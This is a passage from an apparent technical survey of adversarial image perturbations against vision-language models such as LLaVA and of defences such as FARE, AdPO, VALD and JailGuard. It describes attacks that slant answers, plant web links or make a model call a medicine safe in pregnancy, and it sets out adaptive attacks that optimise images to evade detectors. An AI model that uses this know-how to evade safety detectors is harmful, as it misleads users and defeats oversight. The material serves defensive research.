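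Putting a warning in the prompt takes even less effort, but it helps much less. The same team told models that the image might be adversarial, or that it certainly was, and also tried placing random strings or sentences before the question. These prompts helped ordinary LLaVA very little under a strong attack.

### Training an encoder to hold still

Cleaning the image would be unnecessary if the encoder barely reacted to perturbations. But it is difficult to train such an encoder without making the VLM perform worse, because the VLM's language model was trained on the original encoder's vectors.

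In an early attempt to train the encoder to resist attacks, Mao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on perturbed ImageNet photographs and their labels, a method they named TeCoA. Its loss depends only on whether each image's embedding points in the same direction as the embedding of the right label. LLaVA also relies on the lengths of the embeddings and on the embeddings of things without an ImageNet label, and fine-tuning with this loss can change both.

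Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, dropped the labels. Their method, FARE, compares the new encoder $\phi$ with the original encoder $\phi_0$:

$$L(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

For each training photograph $x$, a gradient search looks for the perturbed version $z$, within the budget $\epsilon$, whose new embedding is furthest from the original embedding of $x$. Training then adjusts $\phi$ to reduce that distance. This training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computing used to train the original CLIP. The finished encoder replaces the old one in a VLM without further training of the other parts.

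Under this formula, every version of the image within the budget has a new embedding at most $\sqrt{L}$ from the clean image's original embedding. The clean image is one of these versions, so its own embedding moves by at most $\sqrt{L}$, which keeps the encoder compatible with the rest of the VLM. The new embeddings of any two versions are also within $2\sqrt{L}$ of each other, so if $L$ is small, the attacker can barely move the embedding.

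FARE should limit both kinds of biased answer because it restricts how much a perturbation can move the embedding. The perturbation has to move the embedding whether the attacker wants the model to perceive a different medicine or to follow a hidden prompt.

The argument is weaker for slant. Changing the subject takes a large shift in the encoder's output, but the right small shift might be enough to change the tone, and the loss does nothing to make the language model less sensitive to small shifts. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained encoders with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, while the main slant experiments used 32/255. Borders and patches fall outside any such budget.

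The team's closest test to a slant attack used fixed target sentences. In one example at 4/255, an altered street photograph made ordinary LLaVA answer with an invitation to visit a web link. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA described a busy street with many people and cars. This is encouraging for defenders worried about planted links, but the test attack only forces one sentence, which is cruder than a slant attack that gives suitable answers to many questions.

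### How much resistance FARE buys

The comparison by Kadvil and colleagues is more useful for judging defences against plausible false answers, because all three of its attacks make a model describe the wrong picture. The team scored LLaVA's captions by how similar in meaning they were to human-written captions. On clean images, the score was 0.722 with the ordinary encoder and 0.672 with FARE. Under attack, it was 0.268–0.440 with the ordinary encoder and 0.517–0.586 with FARE. FARE recovered 43–67% of the lost similarity, depending on the attack. VALD, the team's own defence, scored higher than FARE on both clean and altered images.

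At lower levels of attack noise, FARE scored between 0.617 and 0.671, and the top of that range is almost exactly its clean score. The encoder apparently resists faint perturbations well but does worse as they grow. The averages don't show how the errors are spread across captions. A score of 0.570 could mean that every caption is a little vague, or that most are fine and some describe a different picture, and only the second would be a serious danger to someone asking about a pill.

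The loss on clean images also varies by task. On LLaVA, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lowered scores by 8% on general questions about photographs and by 26% on TextVQA, which tests questions about text in pictures. That is a serious loss for a service that reads labels, charts or receipts, especially since the text on a package is one of the best protections against a false answer about the product.

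### Training on answers as well as embeddings

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, try to keep more of the clean performance by training on what the whole VLM writes. They show a small VLM a clean image $x$ and an altered version $x'$, and ask it to describe each. Its description of the clean image, $y^+$, serves as the preferred answer, and its description of the altered one, $y^-$, as the rejected answer. The first part of the loss is

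$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x',p)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x',p)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the question, $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely for the clean image and the rejected answer less likely for the altered one. A second part rewards the model for giving $y^+$ when it sees $x'$. Only the image encoder changes, so the team could train it in a VLM with a small, cheap language model and then move it into LLaVA.

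The table compares the encoders inside LLaVA-1.5. The caption scores are CIDEr scores, which measure overlap with the wording of human captions and can exceed 100. The attacks had a budget of 4/255 and were designed to make the output as bad as possible.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Text in pictures, clean | Text in pictures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
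| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.9 |
| AdPO, trained at 2/255 | 115.3 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 |

AdPO loses almost no caption quality on clean images and resists the attack better than either version of FARE, but the attack still more than halves its caption score.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the model output five target sentences, including a false earthquake warning, using 20 images for each. The attack succeeded in all 100 attempts on the original encoder, 3 of 100 on FARE and none of 100 on AdPO. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so this test does not show that AdPO is safer than FARE against such attacks.

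The second part of AdPO's loss trains the model to give the same answer with and without the perturbation, which is what a defence against slant should achieve. But the altered images in its training push the embedding away from the original in whatever direction is easiest, and the rejected answers are mostly bad descriptions. Someone could train the same way on meta-instructions, with slanted answers as the rejected ones. It is an open question whether the resulting encoder would resist slants that were not in its training data.

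### Starting from a resistant encoder

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE and similar methods are limited because they keep the new embeddings close to CLIP's. They used encoders that other researchers had trained from the start on perturbed images, using web-scale collections of captioned images. An existing LLaVA can't interpret these encoders' embeddings, so they retrained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model for each encoder.

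The web-scale encoder resisted attacks much better than the original CLIP and FARE. Under the strongest attack tested at 8/255, captions scored an average of 1 with CLIP, 13 with FARE and 42 with the web-scale encoder of the same size. Accuracy on questions about pictures was 0%, 14% and 26%, respectively. On clean images, the web-scale encoder scored 96 for captions, close to CLIP's 100 and better than FARE's 88. It also kept most of CLIP's ability to answer questions about text in pictures, with 39% accuracy compared with 43% for CLIP and 31% for FARE.

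The team credits large-scale training on paired images and captions, and says that scale with images alone is not enough. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The encoder trained on images alone did badly, but it was also smaller and trained only on ImageNet, so its size or its data could explain the failure.

Adversarial training of the whole VLM helped only when the encoder was already resistant. With the original CLIP, it cut the average caption score on clean images from 100 to 55, and the strongest attack still reduced performance to zero. With the web-scale encoder, it raised accuracy under that attack from 26% to 30% but lowered performance on clean images by about 2 points. The encoder had to stay fixed during this stage, because letting it change lowered caption scores under attack from 44 to 35.

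An encoder trained to resist manipulated images can also make a VLM more prone to ordinary mistakes. On a test of whether models report objects that are not in the picture, LLaVA scored 86 with CLIP, 77 with FARE and 85 with the web-scale encoder plus adversarial training.

These experiments also show how much a robustness score depends on the attack used to measure it. FARE's caption score on one collection at 8/255 was 49 under a standard attack and 18 under a stronger one. The stronger attack uses several reference captions, then attacks the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic. AdPO still did better than FARE under this attack, but Malik and colleagues found both similarly limited.

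### What a guarantee would cover

All the figures so far come from attacks that somebody tried. A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change a stated result. FARE does not provide one, even though its formula contains a maximum over all perturbations, because the gradient search finds a bad perturbation but cannot prove that there isn't a worse one.

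For a model that assigns labels, the best-known way to prove that a small perturbation cannot change the result is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. The defender makes many noisy copies of the image, has the model label each, and takes the most common label. A small perturbation can change the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a clear majority remains the most common.

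Free text has no fixed list of labels, and two good answers to one question may share hardly any words. A guarantee that the wording never changes would be both unattainable and pointless. The defender can instead add a judge that sorts each answer into categories, such as positive or not, and certify the verdict. For slant, the useful quantity is a rate. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the judge finds the answer about a noisy copy of $x$ positive. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the perturbation $\delta$ has an $L_2$ norm of at most $r$, then

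$$h(x+\delta)\le\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h(x))+\frac{r}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This holds for any VLM and any attack within the limit, including one by an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

A useful guarantee requires too much noise. Suppose colour values range from 0 to 1 and 18% of answers about noisy copies of the clean image are positive. With noise of $s=0.5$, which already ruins most pictures, a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 0.5 could raise the rate to 53% without breaking the guarantee. But changing each colour value by up to 8/255 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels can produce a perturbation with a norm of about 12. To guarantee that such a perturbation leaves the rate below 25%, the noise would need a standard deviation about 50 times the full range of a colour value, which would completely obscure the picture.

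Certificates are therefore possible for a VLM with a judge attached, but this method gives no useful one at the perturbation budgets that real attacks use. None of the defences tested above has a certificate for open-ended answers. A proof needs many noisy copies of the image and a statistical estimate of the rate, whereas Malik and colleagues add noise only once. Even a valid certificate would only limit how much a perturbation can change the verdict. The judge could still be wrong about what counts as slanted, and the answer about the clean image could already be wrong.

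## Comparing several answers to the same question

Randomized smoothing labels an image by majority vote over the model's outputs on noisy copies. Other defences compare written answers in a similar way, but don't try to prove robustness. In these consistency checks, the defender asks the model about several versions of an image, or asks about one image in several wordings, and compares the answers. If a perturbation works only on the exact pixels that the attacker tuned, the model should describe the real picture when shown edited copies, and its answer to the attacked image should stand out. Consistency checks work well against plausible false answers, but there is good reason to expect them to work less well against slanted ones.

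### How VALD builds an answer

VALD, the defence by Kadvil and colleagues, combines an embedding check with a comparison of answers. It has four stages.

The first stage makes ten copies of the image by lightly cropping it, hiding some pixels, blurring it or compressing it. The image encoder processes the image and the copies together, and the software averages the similarity between their embeddings:

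$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathrm{sim}\left(f(x),f(T_k(x))\right)$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $T_k$ the $k$-th edit. If the average reaches a threshold, the model answers as usual and the process ends. The team sets the threshold on clean images so that about 95% of them pass, which spares most users the slow later stages.

In the second stage, the VLM writes a separate caption for the suspicious image and each of its ten copies. The third stage measures how much the captions disagree. If they agree closely, the system returns the caption of the original image.

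If the captions disagree, a larger language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, writes a new one in the fourth stage. It receives the eleven captions but not the image, so the perturbation can influence it only through the captions. In the prompt, the team warns the model that the caption of the full image may come from an attack, and instructs it to note which objects appear in most captions, drop details that appear in only one, and combine the rest into one description.

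In a published example, the VLM described an attacked photograph as a coconut beauty product. The captions of the copies agreed on a snowy park with a wooden bench and trees, but some added a bird on the bench or a green object in a tree. The final caption kept the snowy park, bench and trees, and left out the beauty product and the bird.

### Measuring disagreement among three answers

The third stage uses a test from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, a different group from the one behind meta-instructions. It converts each answer into a vector $V_i$ and computes the cosine similarity $S_{i,j}$ between every pair. It then calculates

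$$Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_j |S_{i,j}|},\qquad D_{i,j}=\sum_k Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

$Q_i$ is the distribution of answer $i$'s similarity over all the answers. $D_{i,j}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The detector flags the input if any $D_{i,j}$ reaches the threshold, so a single answer that differs enough from another can trigger it.

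Suppose a model gives three captions for copies of one photograph, with these similarities, invented for illustration:

| Caption | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a dog with a frisbee | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: a dog catching a frisbee | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C: a red fire hydrant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Dividing row A by its sum, 2.1, gives $Q_A$ = (0.476, 0.429, 0.095). Dividing row C by its sum, 1.4, gives $Q_C$ = (0.143, 0.143, 0.714). The divergence between A and B is 0.005, but $D_{C,A}$ is 1.11. JailGuard used a threshold of 0.025 for images, so its detector would flag this image. VALD's language model would then keep the dog and the frisbee, which two of the three captions share, and drop the hydrant.

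JailGuard tested the method on MiniGPT-4 with eight edited copies per image. The test set held 200 images with jailbreak perturbations, 200 images with harmful words written into them, and 600 ordinary inputs. The detector caught 88.25% of the attacks with an overall accuracy of 82.9%, which implies that it also wrongly flagged about 124 of the 600 ordinary inputs (21%). The threshold and the mix of edits were chosen using 70% of the same collection, so results on new images may be worse.

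A false-positive rate of 21% would be far too high for a system that blocks every flagged image. VALD applies the test only to images that have already failed the embedding check, and a false alarm leads to a merged caption instead of a refusal.

### What the vote recovers

Kadvil and colleagues compared VALD with SmoothVLM, a defence against adversarial patches that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024. SmoothVLM makes copies of the image and hides random pixels in each one. A language model then checks whether each copy's caption means the same as the original's, which divides the captions into two groups. The system picks a caption at random from the larger group. Any mistakes in that caption remain, whereas VALD merges captions and can leave out a mistake that appears in only one of them.

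The table gives the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's captions and human-written ones for 1,000 photographs. The attacks had a budget of 16/255.

| Defence | Clean images | MF-ii attack | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | 0.268 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| SmoothVLM | 0.713 | 0.679 | 0.653 | 0.667 |
| SmoothVLM with VALD's edits | 0.722 | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.654 |
| VALD | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.673 |

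Against MF-ii, VALD brings the score back almost to its clean level. Most of the gain comes from using copies at all, since even SmoothVLM reaches 0.679. Better edits add 0.024, and the rest of VALD's method adds 0.013. VALD also helps on a newer model, Qwen3-VL, where MF-ii lowered the score only to 0.534 and VALD raised it to 0.711.

VALD detected at least 91% of the altered images in every test, and more than 99% on LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2. The missed images seem to have been mostly harmless. On Qwen3-VL, where recall was lowest, merging the captions of every image instead of only the flagged ones raised the MixAttack score just from 0.704 to 0.705.

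Precision, the share of flagged images that really were altered, is 1 in the same results, apparently because those rows contain only attacked images, so no false alarm is possible. When Kadvil and colleagues used a mixture with 95% clean images, precision fell to between 0.56 and 0.57. On LLaVA, VALD flagged 4% of clean images, so if one image in 1,000 is altered, only about one flagged image in 41 would be an attack. VALD's flags are therefore a poor basis for accusing anyone of tampering, but they are good enough for deciding when to merge captions, since merging every clean image's captions slightly raised LLaVA's score, from 0.722 to 0.733.

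A defender still has to set the threshold using pictures like those users send. The threshold set on COCO, the main photo collection, wrongly flagged more clean images in a second collection.

A vote also fails when most of the answers share a mistake. In one test, the team added strong noise to a photograph of two motorcycles. Most captions of the edited copies described three motorcycles, so the final caption did too. More copies don't necessarily help. Under M-Attack, which partly resists cropping, the score rose from 0.532 with four copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. The researchers suggest that when too many captions repeat an error, the merging model no longer treats it as an exception.

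All these tests asked for a short description, but a user may want a judgement, such as whether a medicine is safe. A one-word "yes" gives a merging model little information. A defender could first merge several descriptions of the package, then have a text-only model answer from the result. The answering model would not receive the perturbed image, but it could lack lettering that the descriptions omit.

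### Other ways to get a second answer

Partial-perception supervision, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the VLM the answers about edited copies as hints when it looks at the full image again and writes the final answer. Seeing the full image can help the VLM recover details that the hints omit, but it also exposes the VLM to the perturbation again. Kadvil and colleagues left this method out of their comparison on small models because, they say, it needs a stronger VLM, such as GPT-4o mini or Gemini.

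*PDA* (paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation), by Xu, Luo and Liu, changes the question but not the image. A language model without access to the image rewords the user's question in several ways, then splits each version into small questions about single visual facts, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is. The VLM answers these, and the system combines the answers by a vote if the possible answers form a fixed list, and with a language model otherwise. With $N$ rewordings and $K$ small questions for each, the full method needs $N\times K$ answers from the VLM. The version that needs the least computation skips the splitting and votes on $N$ answers.

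PDA needs no access to the model's weights, and Xu and colleagues report that it improves resistance to several image attacks while mostly preserving performance on clean images. They reason that an attacked image often lies close to the boundary between two answers, so a slightly different question can restore the correct one.

Rewording the question should help against a perturbation tuned to one wording. It is less likely to help when the attacker has changed how the model encodes the image. In a common VLM design, the encoder processes the image separately from the question, so the language model receives the same misleading image vectors with every rewording. If those vectors represent an inedible mushroom as an oyster mushroom, the model may well wrongly answer yes to ten different wordings of "Is this edible?" Splitting the question into narrower ones has a better chance of working.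 For example, "What words are printed on the box?" directs the model to evidence that the attacker may have failed to change. Pointing models to the text of a news article defeated one of the attacks described earlier.

Rewording also causes disagreement when nobody has attacked the image. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) measured how often pairs of answers were similar enough to count as consistent. For GPT-4o, 85% of pairs were consistent when the same question was repeated, but only 61% when it was reworded. For LLaVA-1.5, the figure dropped from 100% to 48%. People judged that 93% of a sample of the rewordings kept the original meaning, so faulty rewordings explain only part of the drop. A defender who treated every disagreement as a sign of attack would therefore raise many false alarms. Newer models may be more consistent, but it is easy to measure how often rewording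 changes any model's answers before turning such an alarm on.

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) has an image generator draw a new picture from the VLM's caption. An image encoder then embeds both pictures, and the detector flags the original if the two embeddings are too far apart. For example, if an altered photograph of a dog makes the VLM describe a fire hydrant, the generator draws a hydrant, which should not resemble the photograph. *DE-FIVE* incorrectly describes the method as comparing an image with a denoised copy.

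With ten randomly chosen encoders, similarity on BLIP-2 averaged 0.695 for clean photographs and 0.467 for attacked ones, and the detector was right 93.8% of the time. On LLaVA, under a different attack, the averages were 0.742 and 0.632, and accuracy was 82%. The averages also shift a lot with the choice of encoders, so the detector's threshold has to match the encoders in use. In one configuration with a single encoder, attacked images on LLaVA averaged 0.724, above the 0.680 for clean images in another.

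MirrorCheck also depends on the checking encoder recognising the original picture from the perturbed version. Suppose an attacker has made a medicine box look like a supplement to many encoders at once. The VLM describes a supplement, the generator draws one, and the checking encoder finds that the drawing matches the input. Because the attacker may have used the same encoder, Fares and colleagues check with several chosen at random, but that may not be enough against perturbations made to transfer between encoders.

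### Why slant can survive all of these checks

VALD's first stage may let most slanted images on LLaVA through, so they would never reach the vote. On LLaVA, the best single edit in the earlier embedding comparison would catch only about 23% of images that carry meta-instructions. VALD detects over 99% on LLaVA, but it was tested on attacks that make the model describe a different picture. Such attacks probably have to move the embedding further than attacks that change the tone. This explanation for the gap is an inference, because the two studies also used different edits and pictures.

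The disagreement test is also poorly suited to detecting slant, because it measures whether answers are about the same thing. Suppose two answers about a stock chart call the stock a promising buy, and a third, about a copy on which the attack failed, says only that the price rose. If the two slanted answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.8 to the neutral one, the largest divergence is about 0.019, below JailGuard's threshold of 0.025. The test would miss the attack even though one answer had lost its slant. These similarities are again invented, and real ones depend on how the software converts text to vectors.

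JailGuard scored much lower on meta-instructions than on jailbreaks in the *DE-FIVE* tests, which fits this explanation. The other half of VALD, which merges captions, has a different problem because its effect depends on how often the slant appears.

A majority vote suppresses a slant that appears in a minority of answers and strengthens one that appears in most. Suppose the model gives eleven answers and the attack works independently on each. In the earlier results, an attacker's web address appeared in 25% of LLaVA's answers. At that rate, the address would appear in six or more of the eleven answers only about 3% of the time, so the vote would nearly always remove it. In the *Phi* tests, LLaVA-1.5 chose the critical answer about the city 74% of the time. At that rate, the critical answer would win the vote about 96% of the time.

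Edited copies should improve these odds if the edits weaken the attack, as JPEG compression did on MiniGPT-4. But the edits have to suit the attack. The crop that worked best for VALD keeps 95% of the width and height, so it removes a total of about 17 pixels from each dimension of a 336-pixel image. The visible border in the *Phi* tests was 42 pixels wide on each side, so most of it would remain in every cropped copy.

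VALD's merging prompt might not remove a slant even when the copies disagree about it. The prompt focuses on objects, their attributes and their relationships, so a merging model could correctly describe a chart with a rising line and still keep the enthusiastic tone of a slanted answer. The caption scores would not measure this, because an enthusiastic but accurate description can still be close in meaning to a human caption.

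Rewording the question is unlikely to help much either. Meta-instructions already work on questions outside the attacker's search, so they can handle the kind of variation PDA introduces. PDA's small questions look more useful because they leave less room for opinion. "What was the price at the start?" and "What was it at the end?" each have one right answer, and a text-only model could then judge the stock from those facts. This would not stop a perturbation that adds a promotion to every reply, but the same unrelated sentence would be easy to spot in answers about prices.

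MirrorCheck has the weakest signal to detect, because it relies on an attacked caption departing from what the image shows, and a slanted caption may still match the image. For example, "A chart showing strong, encouraging growth" should still lead the generator to draw a rising chart. The drawing might be a little brighter, but the encoder would have to detect that among all the other differences between a generated picture and a photograph.

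### Comparing tone instead of content

A defender who is worried about slant can keep the copies but change what the check measures. Instead of testing whether the answers are about the same thing, the check scores how favourable each one is towards the subject. If $T(x)$ is a cleaned copy of the image and $s$ the score, the average difference over $n$ questions is

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s\left(\theta(p_i,x)\right)-s\left(\theta(p_i,T(x))\right)\right]$$

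A large $d$ in either direction suggests that cleaning removed something that was biasing the answers.

Comparing the model's answers about two versions of an image largely avoids the need for an agreed neutral answer. Both versions show the same subject, such as a birthday party or a rising share price, so most of the cheerfulness that the subject adds to the answers cancels out. So does any bias about the subject that the model learned in training. Asking about both versions in the same words also cancels the effect of a leading question.

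But cleaning an image can itself change the answer's tone, as JPEG compression may have done on MiniGPT-4. A defender therefore has to measure $d$ on many clean images and flag only values outside the usual range.

The check also needs many answers. MiniGPT-4's rate of positive answers fell from 44% before compression to 23% after it. To detect this drop with the same error limits as in the earlier calculations, a defender who only counts positive answers would need about 85 answers for each version of the image. Pairing the questions and using a finer score should lower that number, but it would still be far too high for one user's question. It may be reasonable for an image that thousands of people are viewing.

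Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked GPT-5.2 to rate each answer from 1 to 5 for sentiment towards a named company, ignoring the overall tone of the text. This score suits the task because it should avoid a mistake that general sentiment classifiers can make, such as treating a cheerful description of a street as praise for the coffee shop in it. On 100 answers, GPT-5.2's division into positive and negative agreed with the human majority 91.5% of the time.

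The defender also has to ask about the right subject. Visual Memory Injection plants a recommendation that appears only when the conversation turns to the attacker's chosen topic, such as stocks, phones or political parties. To catch it, the defender would have to ask about both versions in a conversation on that topic, but may not know what it is.

### Comparing different models

If cleaning doesn't remove the slant, the model will give the same biased answer for the original and cleaned images. The defender can then ask other models the same question. Liao and colleagues built VISTA to find models that have learned an unusual stance, such as hostility to one company, but a defender can use the same comparison to check a suspicious image.

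VISTA collects ten answers from each of several models to the same question about the same image. A small language model groups answers whose main claims imply each other. VISTA then calculates how a model's answers spread over the groups, and compares this with the average spread for the other models. The suspicion score for model $i$ is

$$\left[\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{H_i}{\log 10}\right)+\tfrac12 c_i\right]\times\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}(P_i,P_{avg})}{\ln 2}}$$

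$H_i$ is the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero when they all fall into one group, and $c_i$ is the share of answers in the largest group. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answer distribution $P_i$ and the average distribution of the other models, $P_{avg}$. The second factor ranges from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. A score of 0.6 or more triggers a human review. A model reaches that score only if its answers are consistent with each other and differ from the other models' answers.

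The team tested VISTA on unperturbed images. They trained 15 models to be negative about a particular company, using 100 biased examples for each model. VISTA flagged 14 of them. It also flagged two of 15 models with similar but neutral extra training, and one of 15 with no extra training. The paper separately reports 91.6% recall and 82.2% precision, but no count out of 15 gives 91.6%, so the counts are easier to interpret.

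An attack that biases every answer would score highly. If all ten of one model's answers about a chart recommend buying, while on average two in ten of the other models' answers do and the rest say that the evidence is mixed, the score is 0.78. Real slant attacks are often less uniform. If only four of the ten answers recommend buying, the score falls to 0.12, well below the threshold, even though the attack has doubled the rate of buy recommendations. Someone using VISTA's idea against altered images should therefore compare the rates directly, over more answers, without requiring a model's answers to agree. The grouping also ignores wording, so it may put a warm and a cool statement of the same claim together. The sentiment score measures tone better.

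Disagreement between models doesn't show that anyone has altered the image. In Liao and colleagues' audit of existing models, LLaVA-NeXT framed nearly all of its answers about McDonald's around labour exploitation and harm to health, while other models gave mixed descriptions. Nobody had perturbed those pictures. Comparing both models and copies helps to separate the possible causes:

| | Cleaning leaves the stance unchanged | Cleaning changes the stance |
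|---|---|---|
| **Other models take the same stance** | An ordinary image, or an attack that transfers and survives cleaning | An attack that transfers but doesn't survive cleaning |
| **Other models take a different stance** | One model's learned bias, or an attack on it that survives cleaning | An attack on one model that doesn't survive cleaning |

These are only the most likely explanations, because cleaning can also change an answer by destroying real detail. The top-left cell is the hardest to interpret, because an ordinary image and a very successful attack give the same result. VISTA has this limitation even without an attacker. All six models in the audit were moderately negative about government surveillance, so none received a high score.

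### When the second opinion shares the mistake

Comparing answers from different models helps only when the attack doesn't transfer between them. For attacks that slant answers, a commercial model might serve as a check on an open one, though the main evidence for this is a single test in which the attack failed on GPT-4o.

Attacks transfer between models much more strongly when the false answer is plausible. When Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues asked six models about the altered picture of Roaccutane, five called the medicine safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a warning. A majority vote would have approved the drug, and repeating the question to any of those five models would have produced the same false answer each time.

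A rule of stopping at a single well-founded objection when the stakes are high would have caught this error. Gemini's answer named a different product, which someone could check against the box. The rule would also cause more false alarms, since any one model's ordinary mistake could block a correct answer. It also fails if every model makes the same error. This nearly happened with one of the altered news articles, where every model except Llama 4 Maverick named Elon Musk in every attempt.

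Searching the web with the image is a less independent check than it seems, because a search engine that compares embeddings can misread the picture in the same way as the VLM. The altered photograph of Donald Trump, for example, misled Google's reverse image search. When Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues searched for an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy, Google, Yandex and Bing all returned only generic results.

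A search is more independent when it starts from something the perturbation can't affect. A user can type in the name printed on the medicine box, or a shop can look up the product number in its own catalogue, and then compare the result with the VLM's answer. The name or number has to be right, so it has to come from a person or a separate record, not from the VLM being checked.

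## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most results for the defences above come from images that nobody designed to get past them. An attacker who reads the defender's paper can try to design one that does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is fully specified and uses knowledge of how the defence works. Such an attacker is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what they can access and how much they may change. If the defender then modifies the defence, the attacker can design a new attack against it.

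### What a fair test contains

The attacker's search has to account for the whole defence. Suppose a system cleans each image before the VLM answers, and also blocks any image whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold $t$. Both steps may involve random choices, written $r$. An attacker who knows the system looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_r\left[\sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(\theta(p_i,\,T_r(x+\delta)),\,y_i^{(z)}\right)+\lambda\max\left(0,\;D_r(x+\delta)-t\right)\right]$$

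where $T_r$ is the cleaning step, $D_r$ is the suspicion score, and the other symbols are those of the slant attack described earlier. The first term rewards biased answers about the cleaned image, because that is the image the model receives. The second term is zero while the score stays below the threshold, so the search spends no effort on making the image look cleaner than it needs to. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much evading the detector matters compared with biasing the answer. For a plausible false answer, the first term would instead measure how far the cleaned image's embedding is from the target picture's.

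$\mathbb{E}_r$ is an average over the random choices. If the defence adds random noise, a perturbation tuned to one noise pattern will probably fail on the next. The attacker therefore draws several patterns at each step, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a standard technique, called expectation over transformation.

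Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker's search. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded numbers the same. The gradient through that step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the search stalls, and a tester can easily mistake this for a resistant model. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) gets around the problem by running the real compression when computing the model's answer, but replacing it with a smoother function when computing the gradient. If the defence cleans the image, it often works to compute the gradient as if the cleaning changed nothing, because a cleaned image looks much like the original. Attackers can also use search methods that need no gradients.

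The search also needs the right objective. Tramèr and colleagues found many evaluations in which even a perfect search could have failed, because a better loss value did not reliably mean a more successful attack. Researchers could easily make this mistake when testing for slanted answers. If they search only for images that produce one stock sentence, and the defence prevents it, they have learned little about an attacker who would accept any favourable answer.

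Scoring attacks separately can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose one attack beats a defence on half of the test images and a second attack beats it on the other half. Each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting a defence as beaten on an image if any of the attacks succeeds. An attack should count as successful only if the image both evades the detector and draws the biased answer.

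### What happened to earlier defences

Most known examples of broken defences come from models that label images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors, many of which failed even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. They concluded that the properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Detectors that look for unusual frequencies, odd attention patterns or embeddings that shift under editing may likewise rely on traces left only by the attacks that researchers have tried so far.

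According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that their own developers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team picked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary model. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

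Almost all thirteen defences had come with adaptive tests. A common fault was reusing an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so running a standard attack program isn't enough to show that a defence works. The team chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But it does show that a claim to have tested against adaptive attacks is, on its own, weak evidence that a defence works.

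One method that evaded detectors was to alter an image so that its internal representation matched that of an ordinary image from another class. The attack on the Roaccutane picture works in much the same way, although its makers were not trying to evade a detector.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection and correct classification are closely linked, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. A system that can either label an image or reject it is robust on image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. One can turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

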